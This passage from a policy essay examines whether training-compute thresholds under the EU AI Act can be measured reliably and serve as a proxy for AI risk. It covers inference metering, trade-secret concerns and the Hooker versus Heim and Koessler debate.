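A developer could count the operations its model performs for customers, since cloud companies already meter usage for billing. But it can't know before training how people will use the model. Ord points out that a threshold covering the compute used to serve customers would depend on the use as well as the model. One customer may want a single sentence, while another leaves the same model working for a week. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, as Ansari notes.

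A compute estimation plan can keep up with changes in training but would not measure what happens afterwards, so rules for deployed models would need separate tools. Ansari rates twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate, however, against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

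### Trade secrets

The number of chips in a run gives rivals an idea of what a company can afford, the chips' utilisation shows how good its engineers are, and the run's dates suggest when a product will appear. Developers guard all three. In 2025 Heim and colleagues observed that, among companies with specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it had allocated its compute.

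If monitoring plans needed prior approval, an authority would receive the information in them before the run, when it is most valuable to a competitor. Casper and colleagues list the risk to sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own reporting proposal. An office that held every leading developer's plans would also be an attractive target for spies.

Requiring two estimation methods makes the problem worse. Anyone who knows the compute and the number of training tokens can work out the approximate size of a dense model. For example, a dense model trained with 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 24 trillion tokens has about 400 billion parameters.

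Heim and Koessler reply that outsiders can verify compute without seeing a model's design or data, because the company that supplies the chips can monitor how much compute its customer uses. This works for the hardware-based estimate. An official could check the architecture-based estimate by inspecting the calculation at the developer's office and taking away only the result.

Developers also have to document much of this already under the AI Act, so the main change would be that the authority saw some of it earlier. Emissions operators face a similar confidentiality problem, because fuel data can reveal how much a factory produces. The public can see each plant's annual total, but an operator may mark information in its emissions report as commercially sensitive. The same division between public totals and sensitive details would suit compute, provided that the authority can keep its own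 systems secure.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Even if an authority satisfied all five premises, its accurate compute figure could still be a poor guide to danger. This was Hooker's main objection in 2024, when she called compute thresholds as then implemented "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that better data and training techniques let small models overtake large ones, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B.

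The example is less striking when the models are compared by compute instead of size. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. By the simple formula, Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama used 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon was still the worse model, despite using about five times as much compute.

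Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They say that training compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, that performance correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They disagree with Hooker about the implications, because they think a crude measure is good enough for a first filter that triggers cheap, provisional duties. They think Hooker's essay neglects this function. They also point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user count is also an imprecise measure of harm, but regulators can use it to decide where to look first.

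Later work has mostly moved towards Hooker's doubts about compute as a proxy and towards Heim and Koessler's view that it should serve as a first screen. In 2025 Heim and colleagues wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. They still considered compute the best proxy available before deployment, and recommended using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. Scher and Thiergart thought that the size of a training run was unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using training compute alone, partly because compute does not reflect how widely people adopt a model. Ansari rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but would keep the thresholds as a first screen.

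Even as a first screen, compute misses some dangers entirely. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the compute used in a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A threshold low enough to stop this would also catch much ordinary research and business. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects more generally that the AI Act's one-dimensional thresholds depart from the law's original technological neutrality.

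The alternatives to compute thresholds are harder to measure. Hooker proposes replacing a compute threshold with an index of several measures and adjusting the threshold each year to a percentile of the models released. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for dangerous capabilities on the expected harm from misuse, but it still lacks important expert estimates for biological risks.

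*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) distinguishes how easily a quantity can be measured from how well it predicts risk. Training compute may be easy to measure but a poor predictor of risk, while statistics on how people use a released model may be hard to measure but predict risk well. A better estimation plan can make a measurement more accurate, but it can't make the quantity a better predictor. Suppose that improved techniques cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. A 30 percent error in measuring compute would matter about as much as three or four months of such progress.

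Compute should still be measured carefully despite doubts about it as a proxy, and the critics don't claim otherwise. Hooker calls for clear and consistent guidance on counting FLOP, and so does *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, an AI company whose research lab Hooker led. Her percentile rule would need comparable figures from many developers if it used compute as one of its measures, whereas a fixed threshold needs good figures only from developers close to it.

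How accurately compute needs to be measured depends on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration because a company caught by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. For that purpose, a 30 percent margin is accurate enough and prior approval seems excessive. If crossing a threshold could stop a release, developers would dispute much smaller differences, and an approved method would be much more valuable. The argument for copying the emissions rules is therefore strongest for decisions like stopping a release, for which compute is least suitable.

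Prior approval might do more good if regulators applied it to the capability tests that follow the first screen. A developer that chooses a test after seeing how its model performs is tempted to pick one that gives a favorable result, as is a developer that chooses a counting rule on the last day of training. An authority could remove that temptation by approving the test beforehand. Accuracy tiers would be harder to apply to these tests, because a fuel meter can be checked against a known weight, but there is no reference model whose dangerousness is known to within 5 percent.
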